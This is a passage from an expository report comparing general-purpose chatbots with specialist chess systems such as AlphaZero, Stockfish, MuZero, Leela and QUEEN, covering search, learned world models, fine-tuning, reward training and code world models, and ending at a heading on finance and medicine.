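Reasoning helped in every type of position, but GPT-5 still lost the equivalent of a knight or bishop per move when pieces were placed randomly. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because 1,000 tokens of it removed 22.5% of the loss in familiar positions and only 3.8% with randomly placed pieces. That conclusion depends on measuring the gain as a percentage. The same 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by about 12 centipawns in familiar positions and 32 with randomly placed pieces, although familiar positions leave little room for improvement. Neither measure shows that reasoning only retrieves what a model has memorised, and the drop from 493 to 72 after random moves is hard to explain as retrieval.

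Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether models recognise the same position when it looks different. They removed all the pawns from 500 positions and rotated each board by 180°, so that a piece on a1 moved to h8. Only pawns have a fixed direction of movement, so a position without pawns or castling rights has the same value for each side after rotation. Castling was possible in 223 of the original positions, but Hu and colleagues used Stockfish to exclude pairs with clearly different values.

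Six chatbots estimated the value of the original and rotated versions of each position in centipawns. Even the most consistent chatbot gave estimates within 300 centipawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. That tolerance is strict for positions in which one side may be many pawns ahead, and pawnless boards full of pieces are strange even before rotation. The chatbots' explanations are more revealing. In 1,324 answers, the chatbots called a rotated position illegal or impossible, and in 818 of these they said it was because one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. In one answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported white kings on both d1 and e1.

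The prompt described the board completely, so these are errors in reading the board, not in remembering it. The models did much better on a left-right mirror image, where the best of them gave consistent estimates for 76% of the pairs. A mirror image keeps every piece on its own row, but the rotation usually put White's king on the seventh or eighth row, where it rarely stands in real games. So the models' reading of a FEN seems to depend partly on where pieces usually stand.

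Of the six models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash used written reasoning. It rejected 96% of the illegal positions, more than any other model, but it also failed on the rotated boards. It is a small model from 2025 and sometimes reached its token limit before answering, so its failure is weak evidence about how today's strongest reasoning models would do.

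## How do models built for a single game compare?

A chess engine doesn't misread a rotated board, because ordinary program code stores the position and works out the legal moves. To choose a good one, the strongest engines combine a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess from the rules alone, without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program improves this network by playing against itself:

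1. Before each move, it runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, and the network then supplies p and v for that position.
2. The program averages the values of v along each line and chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each one.
3. After the game, training moves v towards the actual result z, and p towards π, the share of simulations that each move received.

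The quantity that training reduces is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the moves a, and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small.

In a simple form of the search rule, each simulation picks the move with the highest score

Q + c P √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value found so far after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total number of simulations, and c is a constant. With c = 1, N = 100 and values between 0 and 1, a move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.6 and n = 60 scores about 0.60, and a move with Q = 0.55, P = 0.1 and n = 5 scores about 0.72. The search therefore tries the second move next, even though the network gave it a low probability. The search can correct the network this way, and training then builds the correction into the network.

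AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a match of 100 games, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, though the two ran on different hardware.

### Stockfish

Stockfish, an open-source engine, uses far less computation on each position. Its alpha-beta search skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose it has found a move for White that guarantees an even position. If Black can win a rook in reply to the next candidate move, Stockfish doesn't need to examine Black's other replies.

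The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat evaluated positions with a weighted sum of human-designed features, such as pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish now uses a small, fast neural network. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network in Stockfish 16 learned from the evaluations of an earlier version that used human heuristics. Stockfish's developers released version 19 in September 2026 with an improved network, and measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18 (Stockfish, 2026).

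### MuZero learns its own rules

AlphaZero's search uses programmed rules to update the position, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. MuZero, its successor, replaces all three with a learned model, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It has three parts:

s⁰ = h(positions so far)
(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
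(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the game so far into an internal state. For each move in the search, g computes the next internal state and any reward, and f gives the move probabilities and expected result. Training follows real games five moves ahead and adjusts all three functions together, without requiring the internal state to match the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Software uses the rules to remove illegal moves at the start of each MuZero search. Nothing blocks them deeper in the search, but the network soon learns not to predict them because they never occur in its games. A language model trained on game records has to learn legality in much the same way.

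MuZero's dynamics function g is the updating rule of a domain model. The search uses g by design, so we don't need an intervention to show that it affects the moves, but this doesn't tell us how complete g is. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's models were more accurate for sequences of actions it was likely to choose. If that holds for chess, a superhuman player may have a poor model of moves it would never play.

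### How much comes from search?

Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same method, with and without search. The table gives ratings from a tournament among the programs. The scale is tied to one program's Lichess rating against other bots.

| Engine | Network picks the move directly | Network compares the positions after each legal move | Search with 400 simulations |
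|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search raises AlphaZero's rating by 693 points over choosing a move directly, and Leela's by 566. Stockfish depends on search even more. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates it 860 points higher when it can examine 3,000 positions per move than when it can examine 10.

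A better network also helps when the search stays the same. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) replaced an older Leela network with a transformer of about the same size and gained over 100 points at each of three time limits. The new design treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adapts the connections between squares to how pieces move. Leela won three Top Chess Engine Championship events with this design, beating Stockfish in the final of one. Stockfish is still generally considered the strongest engine, however.

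Without search, the new network reached a rating of 2466 by comparing the positions after each legal move. This is about the same as AlphaZero's rating with 400 simulations in the earlier tournament. The same reference program was rated 2299 in both tournaments, so the ratings are roughly comparable. BT4, another recent Leela network, also played without search and won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

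### A network trained on Stockfish's judgements

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know how much of a search-based chess engine's skill a neural network could learn. They took ten million human games from Lichess and had the engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates from the move and the position's FEN, a text description of the board. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

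The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people resign lost positions while bots play on, because bots punish tactical mistakes more severely, and because ratings from the two groups may not be comparable.

The network cannot detect that a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw, because a FEN omits the earlier positions. It can also fail to win from winning positions. The training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, so the network rates a mate in three moves no higher than a mate in five and may switch between winning plans without completing any. To prevent this, the program uses Stockfish when the five best moves all have predicted winning chances above 99%. The published ratings therefore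 include a small contribution from a search engine.

The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. On the same puzzles, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 66.5%, while AlphaZero's network scored 56.1% when it picked moves directly. A general text predictor therefore solved more tactical puzzles than a superhuman specialist's network, although that network was designed to guide a search rather than play alone.

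### Future moves inside Leela's network

A network that plays well without an external search might still look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a Leela network with 109 million parameters, using 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

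For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that greatly affected the network's answer but hardly affected a weaker network's. They ran the network on both boards, then copied the activations for a single square from the changed board into the run on the original. If the answer got worse, that square's activations had carried information the network needed.

In the middle layers, the destination of White's second move (h4 in the example) was especially important. Replacing its activations in one layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, replacing the activations of the next most important square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the second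 move's destination to the first move's. A probe could predict White's second move with 92% accuracy.

Leela's network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, which goes beyond the evidence for Othello-GPT's internal board. But the researchers selected puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead. In 83% of them, Black's reply landed on the square White had just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, but that this varies greatly with the position.

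A specialist network can also find the right move by looking ahead and then fail to play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the same network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the solution but the final output did not. The network still showed evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, but its last layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers pushed the activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's own estimate of the result was better for the correct move than for the one it chose, so comparing the two resulting positions would have corrected the mistake.

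### A language-model design trained on games

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that falls between an engine and a chatbot. The team used a 2.7-billion-parameter network with the architecture of Google's Gemini models, but trained it from scratch on text about four games. These include Chess960, in which the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, and Hex, in which players compete to connect opposite sides of a board.

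Each training example contains a position in text form, some or all of the legal moves, and an engine's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. Many examples also require the model to write out the position that results from a move. The model therefore learns the states, the updating rule and the value of each move together, and it can search without a chess program tracking the board.

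The table shows the effect of search. Each game has its own rating scale, where a simple search program with no trained network is rated 0.

| Game | Training positions | No search | 100 simulations | Largest search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3.1 billion | 1367 | 1435 | 1707 (2,000 simulations) |
| Chess960 | 1.2 billion | 1278 | 1377 | 1602 (2,000) |
| Connect Four | 21.8 million | 98 | 342 | 499 (1,000) |
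| Hex | 125.6 million | 713 | 884 | 1048 (500) |

The figures without search for Connect Four and Hex come from a slightly weaker method of scoring moves, which exaggerates the gain from search a little. In Hex, the search also relied on a game program because the model had too little training in updating the position.

Schultz and colleagues estimate the chess ratings as 2923 without search and 3209 with the largest search, on a scale for computer engines. Ruoss and colleagues' network scores 2926 on the same scale, although it was rated 2299 against Lichess bots. The estimate with search is also generous, because 2,000 simulations took an average of 12 minutes per move, far too long for the fast games on which the scale is based.

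The model's best move was legal in 99.9% of puzzle positions and 99.6% of randomly generated boards unlike any in normal play. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in about half of Pleiss and colleagues' randomly arranged positions. The two tests used different boards, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a language-model architecture can learn to apply the rules reliably in unusual positions, given billions of suitable examples.

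Schultz and colleagues also trained the model on written-out search trees, so it could search within a single answer. Like many chatbots, it did better when it could write more tokens. But it writes only positions, moves and values, and cannot hold a conversation.

### Predicting human moves

Like a language model given game records, the Maia engines predict the move a person would make. Maia-3, built by Monroe and colleagues, receives the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. They tested it on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games, leaving out the first ten moves of each game.

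| Model | Parameters | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model, predicted people's chess moves better than Maia-2, an engine built to predict them. This may be partly because GPT-3.5 received the earlier moves and Maia-2 did not, since adding earlier positions substantially improved Maia-3. No model could score 100%, because people choose different moves in the same position.

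A general model comes close to the specialists at predicting what people will play. But it is extremely inefficient, since the smallest Maia-3 predicted moves better with 1/35,000 of the parameters.

### Strength and cost on one scale

Bhaskar and colleagues had chatbots play 32 games each against engines whose strength they had calibrated to the Lichess scale. Both chatbots in the table used a high reasoning setting.

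| Player | Positions examined per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 10 | 1978 |
| Maia-2200 | 1 | 2037 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 2071 |
| Stockfish | 100 | 2085 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 2201 |
| Stockfish | 1,000 | 2597 |
| Median grandmaster | – | 2730 |
| Stockfish | 3,000 | 2838 |

The chatbots played so few games that their ratings could easily be off by 100 points. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating is close to its ChessBenchLLM rating, and even Gemini 4 Carbon's ChessBenchLLM rating would be well below Stockfish's with 1,000 positions.

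Schultz and colleagues measured Stockfish 16 at 350,000 to 700,000 positions per second on a single processor thread. Examining 100 positions takes it less than a third of a millisecond and is enough for it to play about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which often costs more than $15 per game. Examining 3,000 positions takes less than 9 milliseconds and gives it an expected score of about 97% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the Elo formula.

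The specialists are also much smaller. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters, and BT5, a recent Leela network, has 240 million. Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison implies that leading chatbots have trillions, though this can only be an estimate.

Legality is harder to compare fairly. Stockfish, Leela, and the network from Ruoss and colleagues never play an illegal move because software limits them to legal ones, so their perfect records aren't evidence of what the networks have learned. A chatbot restricted to legal moves in the same way would have a perfect record too. Schultz and colleagues' model is a better comparison because it has to produce legal moves itself. Its legality rate in puzzle positions, 99.9%, is barely above the best chatbots' rates on ChessBenchLLM, so its main advantage is in unfamiliar positions and playing strength.

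### What specialists cannot do

Bhaskar and colleagues call chess engines "silent experts" and have connected a Leela network to a language model for that reason. Leela's network produces only move probabilities and the chances of a win, draw or loss. Stockfish can also show its predicted line of play. Neither can explain in words why a move is good or answer a beginner's question about it. A chatbot can, but its explanation may be wrong or unrelated to how it chose the move.

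Specialists also can't learn a new game from its written rules. AlphaZero's training method works for chess, shogi and Go, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. For another game, somebody would have to program the rules and train a new network. Schultz and colleagues trained a single model on four games, but they could do so only because they had an engine or solver to evaluate millions of positions in each.

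A specialist can sometimes handle a close variant of its game. Ruoss and colleagues' network trained only on ordinary chess, where it matched Schultz and colleagues' model playing without search. Schultz and colleagues' model had also trained on Chess960, but the network was only 70 points behind it in that variant.

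## Can a general model be given a better model of one domain?

Developers can add to what a chatbot learned about chess in pretraining by training it further on chess, connecting it to a specialist network such as Leela's, or having it write or call a program that contains the rules. Depending on the method, the domain model is in the chatbot's own parameters, the specialist network, or the program.

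### More chess text

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ChessGPT*, continued training RedPajama, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on chess material including 17.5 million Lichess games, 3 million games between engines, 3.2 million puzzles, about 8,000 books and 245,000 games with written commentary. Most descriptions of the rules are in prose, which networks learn from slowly, so the team added 1.9 million software-generated exercises, such as converting a list of moves into a FEN.

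The extra training greatly improved board tracking. In Toshniwal and colleagues' test, which asks for a legal ending square for a given piece, RedPajama was right in 23% to 52% of real games, depending on their length, while ChessGPT was right in at least 97.7%. When ChessGPT converted a game's move record (PGN) into a string describing the board position (FEN), its answers were about 95% to 97% similar to the correct string, compared with 3% to 9% for RedPajama. That measure is lenient, since a 50-character FEN with one wrong character would still score 98%.

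Feng and colleagues then tuned a second version for conversation, which made its model of chess a little less accurate but easier to use. It tracked the board slightly less well, and on long games the similarity of its FENs fell from 95% to 83%. But the first version often failed to answer coherently when simply asked to convert a PGN, and the conversational version handled such requests better. The first version also found 71% of checkmates in one move when the prompt announced that one was available, but only 27% when it didn't. The conversational version found 57% with the announcement and 59% without it.

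In ChessGPT the domain model is inside the language model, where it may compete with other abilities. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* describes ChessLLM, a language model that reached a rating of 1788 after fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of complete games. According to the paper, such training can leave a model able to produce only fragments of chess notation.

### Why reward alone stalls

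The same paper, by Hwang and colleagues, tests whether models can learn chess from rewards instead. The researchers trained three Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 19,200 puzzle positions. When the reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other, two of the three models learned nothing. Using Ruoss and colleagues' network to give each move partial credit according to its chance of winning worked better, but every model levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of puzzles, compared with the 60% to 80% that the researchers expect of human experts.

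Hwang and colleagues then gave the original models a FEN and one to five moves, and asked for the resulting FEN. None of the models got any right. When they had to pick the better of two moves, the versions tuned to follow instructions were right 52% to 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Hwang and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly amplifies knowledge from pretraining, and that these models had too little. The FEN test can't measure how much they had, because a model that tracked most of the board but misplaced one piece would also score zero. But the explanation fits the mathematics of reward training, in which a move the network almost never tries is reinforced very little.

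Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, supplied more chess knowledge before using any reward:

1. Stockfish worked out the best line of play for each puzzle.
2. Gemini 3 Flash received that line and wrote a few sentences of reasoning, pretending to discover the solution for itself.
3. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned from about 39,000 of these texts.
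4. It then practised on new puzzles, with a reward only for finding Stockfish's move.

The original Qwen model solved almost none of the 900 test puzzles. It solved 40.9% after the third step and 48.1% after the fourth. The finished model, C1-4B, scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash (40.8%) but well below GPT-5 (76.7%) and Gemini 3 Pro (75.4%). It averaged 178 tokens per answer, compared with GPT-5's 12,193.

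Hwang and colleagues had also tried training on written reasoning from OpenAI's o3 before using rewards, but it hadn't helped. They used only 1,000 texts, which may be the main difference. Tang and colleagues raised accuracy from 29.7% to 40.9% by increasing the number of texts from 16,000 to 39,000, while doubling the size of the network added barely a point. *ChessArena* also started with chess knowledge, training Qwen3-8B on ChessGPT's conversations, then on ChessArena's own games, and finally with rewards.

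C1-4B's puzzle score overstates how well it plays chess. Bhaskar and colleagues had it play 32 full games against engines rated 1978 or higher, and it lost them all. They counted a move as a serious mistake if it lowered the expected score by at least 10 percentage points, and in ordinary positions from human games, the model's first choice avoided such mistakes only 38.8% of the time. Unlike most positions in a game, a puzzle always has a winning move to find. C1-4B's prompt also listed every piece and every legal move, so training never required it to track the board or work out the rules.

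### Do the rules come with the skill?

A model trained on successful actions can also learn to do its task without fully learning how the task's world works. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a general model with 9 billion parameters, to write plans. One of their tasks was Blocksworld, in which an arm moves blocks one at a time to build a given stack. The arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block.

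The researchers compared three sets of plans. The first came from a planning program and were at or near the shortest possible, the second were random sequences of valid actions, and the third were random sequences that never returned to an earlier state. All the training problems had three to five blocks. The second column of results shows how often the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one.

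| Training plans | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | Valid actions ranked first | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, no repeated states | 99% | 36% | 53% | 0% |
| From the planning program | 100% | 9% | 59% | 6% |

The 9% does not show that the model was ignorant of the rules, because the shortest plans, like expert chess games, contain no bad or invalid actions. Probes could distinguish valid from invalid actions almost perfectly in all the models, even on the larger problems. But in the models trained on random plans, probes for the state itself could always detect whether the arm was empty but were poor at identifying which block was on which, and those positions make up most of a stack's state. Emami and colleagues call this partial recovery of a world model, but they did not edit the activations to test whether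 the plans depended on it.

The collapse on larger problems is the greater concern in practice. The rules for moving a block are the same with ten blocks as with five, so a planner that used a general model of those rules should have done better.

One remedy is to train a model directly on the domain's states. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict a text environment's reply to each action. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the action might be to open a drawer and the reply a description of what is inside. The fine-tuned models predicted more than 99% of the replies exactly, while the best of seven commercial chatbots predicted 77% after seeing three examples. In a simulated online shop, where search results vary widely, the fine-tuned models predicted 79% and the best chatbot 66%.

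They also tested whether small errors accumulated. An AI agent did a task entirely inside the fine-tuned Qwen model, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real environment. In the household, 59% of these replays succeeded on average, close to the 62% success rate when agents used the real environment from the start. In the shop, 20% succeeded, compared with 30%. Supplying real search results at the start removed nearly all of this loss for one agent, GPT-4o.

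As with Othello and Manhattan, the choice of training data mattered. In a simulated science laboratory, a model trained only on GPT-4o's behaviour was unreliable for the weaker GPT-4o mini, whose replays succeeded about half as often as its real attempts. Training on the behaviour of four different agents raised that ratio to about four-fifths.

The fine-tuned model contains a domain model, but the agent that uses it is a separate chatbot. In the shop, agents could use it to check whether a purchase would complete the task before buying. With up to two checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, while GPT-5's rose only from 51% to 53%.

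### QUEEN: a language model that reads Leela

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton built a much closer connection in QUEEN, a system that plays chess and explains its moves. They joined the Leela network BT5 to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters and little or no chess training. The complete system has about 4 billion parameters.

Leela receives the position as a FEN and computes a set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The language model reads these through cross-attention, a step that lets one network draw on another's activations. Let h be the language model's activations for the token it is processing, and eᵢ Leela's activations for square i. In simplified form, the step computes

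h′ = h + tanh(α) · Σ wᵢ V eᵢ.

The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and determine how much the token draws on each square. V is a learned matrix that converts Leela's activations into a form the language model can use. α starts at zero, so the language model at first works exactly as it did before. As training gradually moves α away from zero, Leela's activations begin to affect the language model. QUEEN has 16 of these connections, which link successive layers of Leela to every second layer of the language model.

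SmolLM3 could not interpret Leela's activations at first, so Bhaskar and colleagues taught it with questions whose answers a program could generate and check. They moved from the current position to positions up to eight moves later:

| Subject | Example | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces now | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Moves and threats now | Which pieces can check the black king? | 98.97% |
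| Pieces later | Which pieces are on the fourth row after White's bishop goes to h4? | 99.97% |
| Moves and threats later | What attacks or defends d5 after White's pawn goes to e4? | 96.07% |

The questions about later positions are the most revealing because Leela could not have computed those positions. It received only the current position, and the moves appeared only in the text of the question. Both original networks stayed fixed during this stage, and training changed only the representations of 76 new tokens for squares and pieces and the connections between the two networks. The combined system still learned to apply moves to a board and predict what was possible afterwards, which is what a domain model has to do.

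### Seven rounds of search

Bhaskar and colleagues next showed the system about 8,600 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, each with a recommended move, a predicted line of play and a few sentences of analysis. The resulting model reached a rating of 1782 but still recommended weak and illegal moves. To improve it, they adapted a basic principle of search, that a position is worth as much as the best position one can reach from it:

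V(s) = max over a of −V(s_a).

Here s_a is the position after move a, and the minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. If three moves lead to positions worth −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 to the opponent, the moves are worth 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4 to the player, who should choose the first.

QUEEN's training applies this principle to explanations as well as to numbers. In each round:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. If all three are mistakes, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst of them.
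2. The model explains the position after each of the three moves. If any of these explanations recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position.
3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three explanations into a new explanation of the original position, with instructions to add nothing of its own.
4. Software discards the new explanation if, according to Stockfish, its line of play is no improvement on the old one. The model then trains on those that remain, typically about 250,000.

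After seven rounds, QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2201) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2071) were far lower. By the Elo formula, QUEEN would score about 95% against Gemini and 97% against Sol. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, even with only 32 games per model.

QUEEN's advantage was smaller when it had to predict a whole line of play. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move avoided a mistake 91.6% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Gemini. Its complete lines were free of mistakes 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for Gemini, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

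### What Leela contributes

To find out how much depends on Leela, Bhaskar and colleagues removed it and gave the language model a written list of the pieces on the board. They kept the same questions and the same explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol but did not run the seven rounds of search, so the fair comparison is with the model rated 1782, not the finished QUEEN. The version without Leela was rated 514, and its first move avoided a mistake in only 9.7% of puzzles, down from 73.9%. Keeping Leela but skipping the questions also gave a rating of 514.

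The true drop may be even larger than 1,268 points, because 514 appears to be the lowest rating the test can give. C1-4B also received a 514 after losing every game. The written list contained the same information as the FEN that Leela receives, so the language model had the facts about the position but lacked what Leela computes from them, such as which moves are good and what they threaten.

GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations mattered less. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced them with explanations that software had assembled from templates and Stockfish's analysis, the first-stage model's rating rose from 1782 to 2115. The version with template explanations was still ahead after three rounds of search, by 2497 to 2346. QUEEN's chess ability evidently came from Leela and Stockfish, although GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the style of its first explanations.

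QUEEN remains weaker than the Leela network it reads, so some of Leela's knowledge is lost when put into words. QUEEN also doesn't simply copy Leela's choice. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it picked Leela's top move 46% of the time, another of Leela's top five 39% of the time, and a different move in the rest.

QUEEN's explanations are also weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol graded them from 1 to 5, along with its own and Gemini's:

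| Model | Considers the relevant lines | Uses chess concepts correctly | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |

A judge that grades its own work may be biased, but Gemini also beat QUEEN clearly on concepts. This may be because Stockfish can identify bad moves during training, but nothing checks whether a move described as a fork attacks two pieces. If the model makes this error, step 3 can carry it into the next round. Better access to a domain model therefore doesn't guarantee accurate statements about the domain.

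Most of QUEEN's chess knowledge is in a separate network, trained only on chess, that is connected to the language model. Some is in the language model itself, because the seven rounds of training changed it too. A general chatbot could in principle have many such connections, but each would need its own specialist network and its own series of training questions.

### Writing the rules as a program

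A chatbot can also write the rules as code for ordinary software to apply. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "code world model" for such a program. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea for two-player games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). They invented four of the games so that no existing code could help.

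The system gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules and records of five games played with random moves. Gemini writes Python functions that update the position, list the legal moves, detect the end of the game and work out the result. Software then turns every step of the recorded games into a test. If the program predicts the wrong position or rejects a legal move, Gemini receives the error message and revises the code, up to 500 times. A tree search then plays the game without further help from Gemini, using the finished program to try out 1,000 continuations before each move.

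For the five games without hidden information, Gemini wrote programs that passed every test. The program for a new chess variant took about five requests on average. The next table shows how these programs, combined with search, did in 200 games against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. Gemini had the same rules and could reason before moving, but had no list of legal moves.

| Game | Wins for program and search | Wins because Gemini forfeited |
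|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 |
| New chess variant | 200 | 189 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 |
| New tic-tac-toe variant | 182 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (195 draws) | 0 |

Because of the forfeits, the results for backgammon and the chess variant provide almost no evidence about strategy. Connect Four and the tic-tac-toe variant are better evidence that search improved the play. The forfeits also show that Gemini could rarely follow the rules of the chess variant through a whole game, even though it could turn them into a correct program. It had trouble applying the rules dozens of times in a row, which is easy for a program.

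Card games were harder because the program also had to work out which hidden cards fit what a player had seen. Lehrach and colleagues report that their method beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games. One of the nine was gin rummy, where the program still failed about a fifth of its tests after 500 requests. It won at gin rummy because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the games. Against a search that used the correct rules, the program forfeited 94% of its games.

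Here the chatbot has written the domain model as a separate program. Anyone can read the code and find the line that stores the positions of the pieces. Marcus argues that language models lack this kind of explicit record. The chatbot is unchanged and can write another program for the next game. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) aims to give much smaller models the same ability.

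### A program can pass its tests and still be wrong

Vafa and colleagues' point that nearly perfect predictions can hide a poor model also applies to programs. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, took a small board game and added a rule that decides unfinished games by counting material. The rule decided only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A program without the rule passed every test based on random games and was right about more than 98% of the positions its search examined. Yet it scored only 40.4% against the same search with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% for equal opponents.

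If a rule matters in a share r of random games, the chance that N such games all miss it is (1 − r)^N. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by c, the cost of not having the rule, to get the expected harm:

harm = c(1 − r)^N.

With r = 0.025, five random games miss the rule 88% of the time, and 100 games miss it 8% of the time. The harm c was 9.1 percentage points, so the expected harm falls from about 8 points to 0.7. Adding games between competent players to the tests can help with far fewer extra games. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, a faulty program passed a test on 2,000 random games but failed when one game by a competent player replaced one of them.

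Models from the GPT-5 family correctly programmed the rules they were given, but they never inferred the missing rule, even when given more examples, including ones chosen to show it. A code world model made this way is therefore only as complete as the written rules. This is not a problem in chess, but it would be in any domain where nobody has written the rules down.

### Calling an engine

For chess, a chatbot doesn't need to write anything, because it can call Stockfish. If the only aim is to choose good moves, this works better than every other method described here, since Stockfish is rated higher than QUEEN even with only a few milliseconds of search.

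The chatbot would still have to send the right position. If it works out the FEN from a long conversation and misplaces a knight, Stockfish will return a strong move for the wrong position. Passing on the list of moves and letting software reconstruct the board avoids much of this risk. The chatbot must then explain the engine's answer, and it can explain a correct answer badly. Tang and colleagues gave Stockfish's best line for every puzzle to Gemini 3 Flash, and found that the reasoning it wrote still became less reliable as the puzzles got harder.

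## Does the comparison come out the same way outside games?

General models have done much better against specialist models in finance and medicine than against chess engines. Chess engines had a head start of decades over chatbots, and the rules they need fit into a short program. Few other domains are like that. In finance and medicine, much of the subject matter is in writing, and the usual specialist is a language model with extra training in the domain, whereas AlphaZero was trained without any text.

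### Finance and medicine

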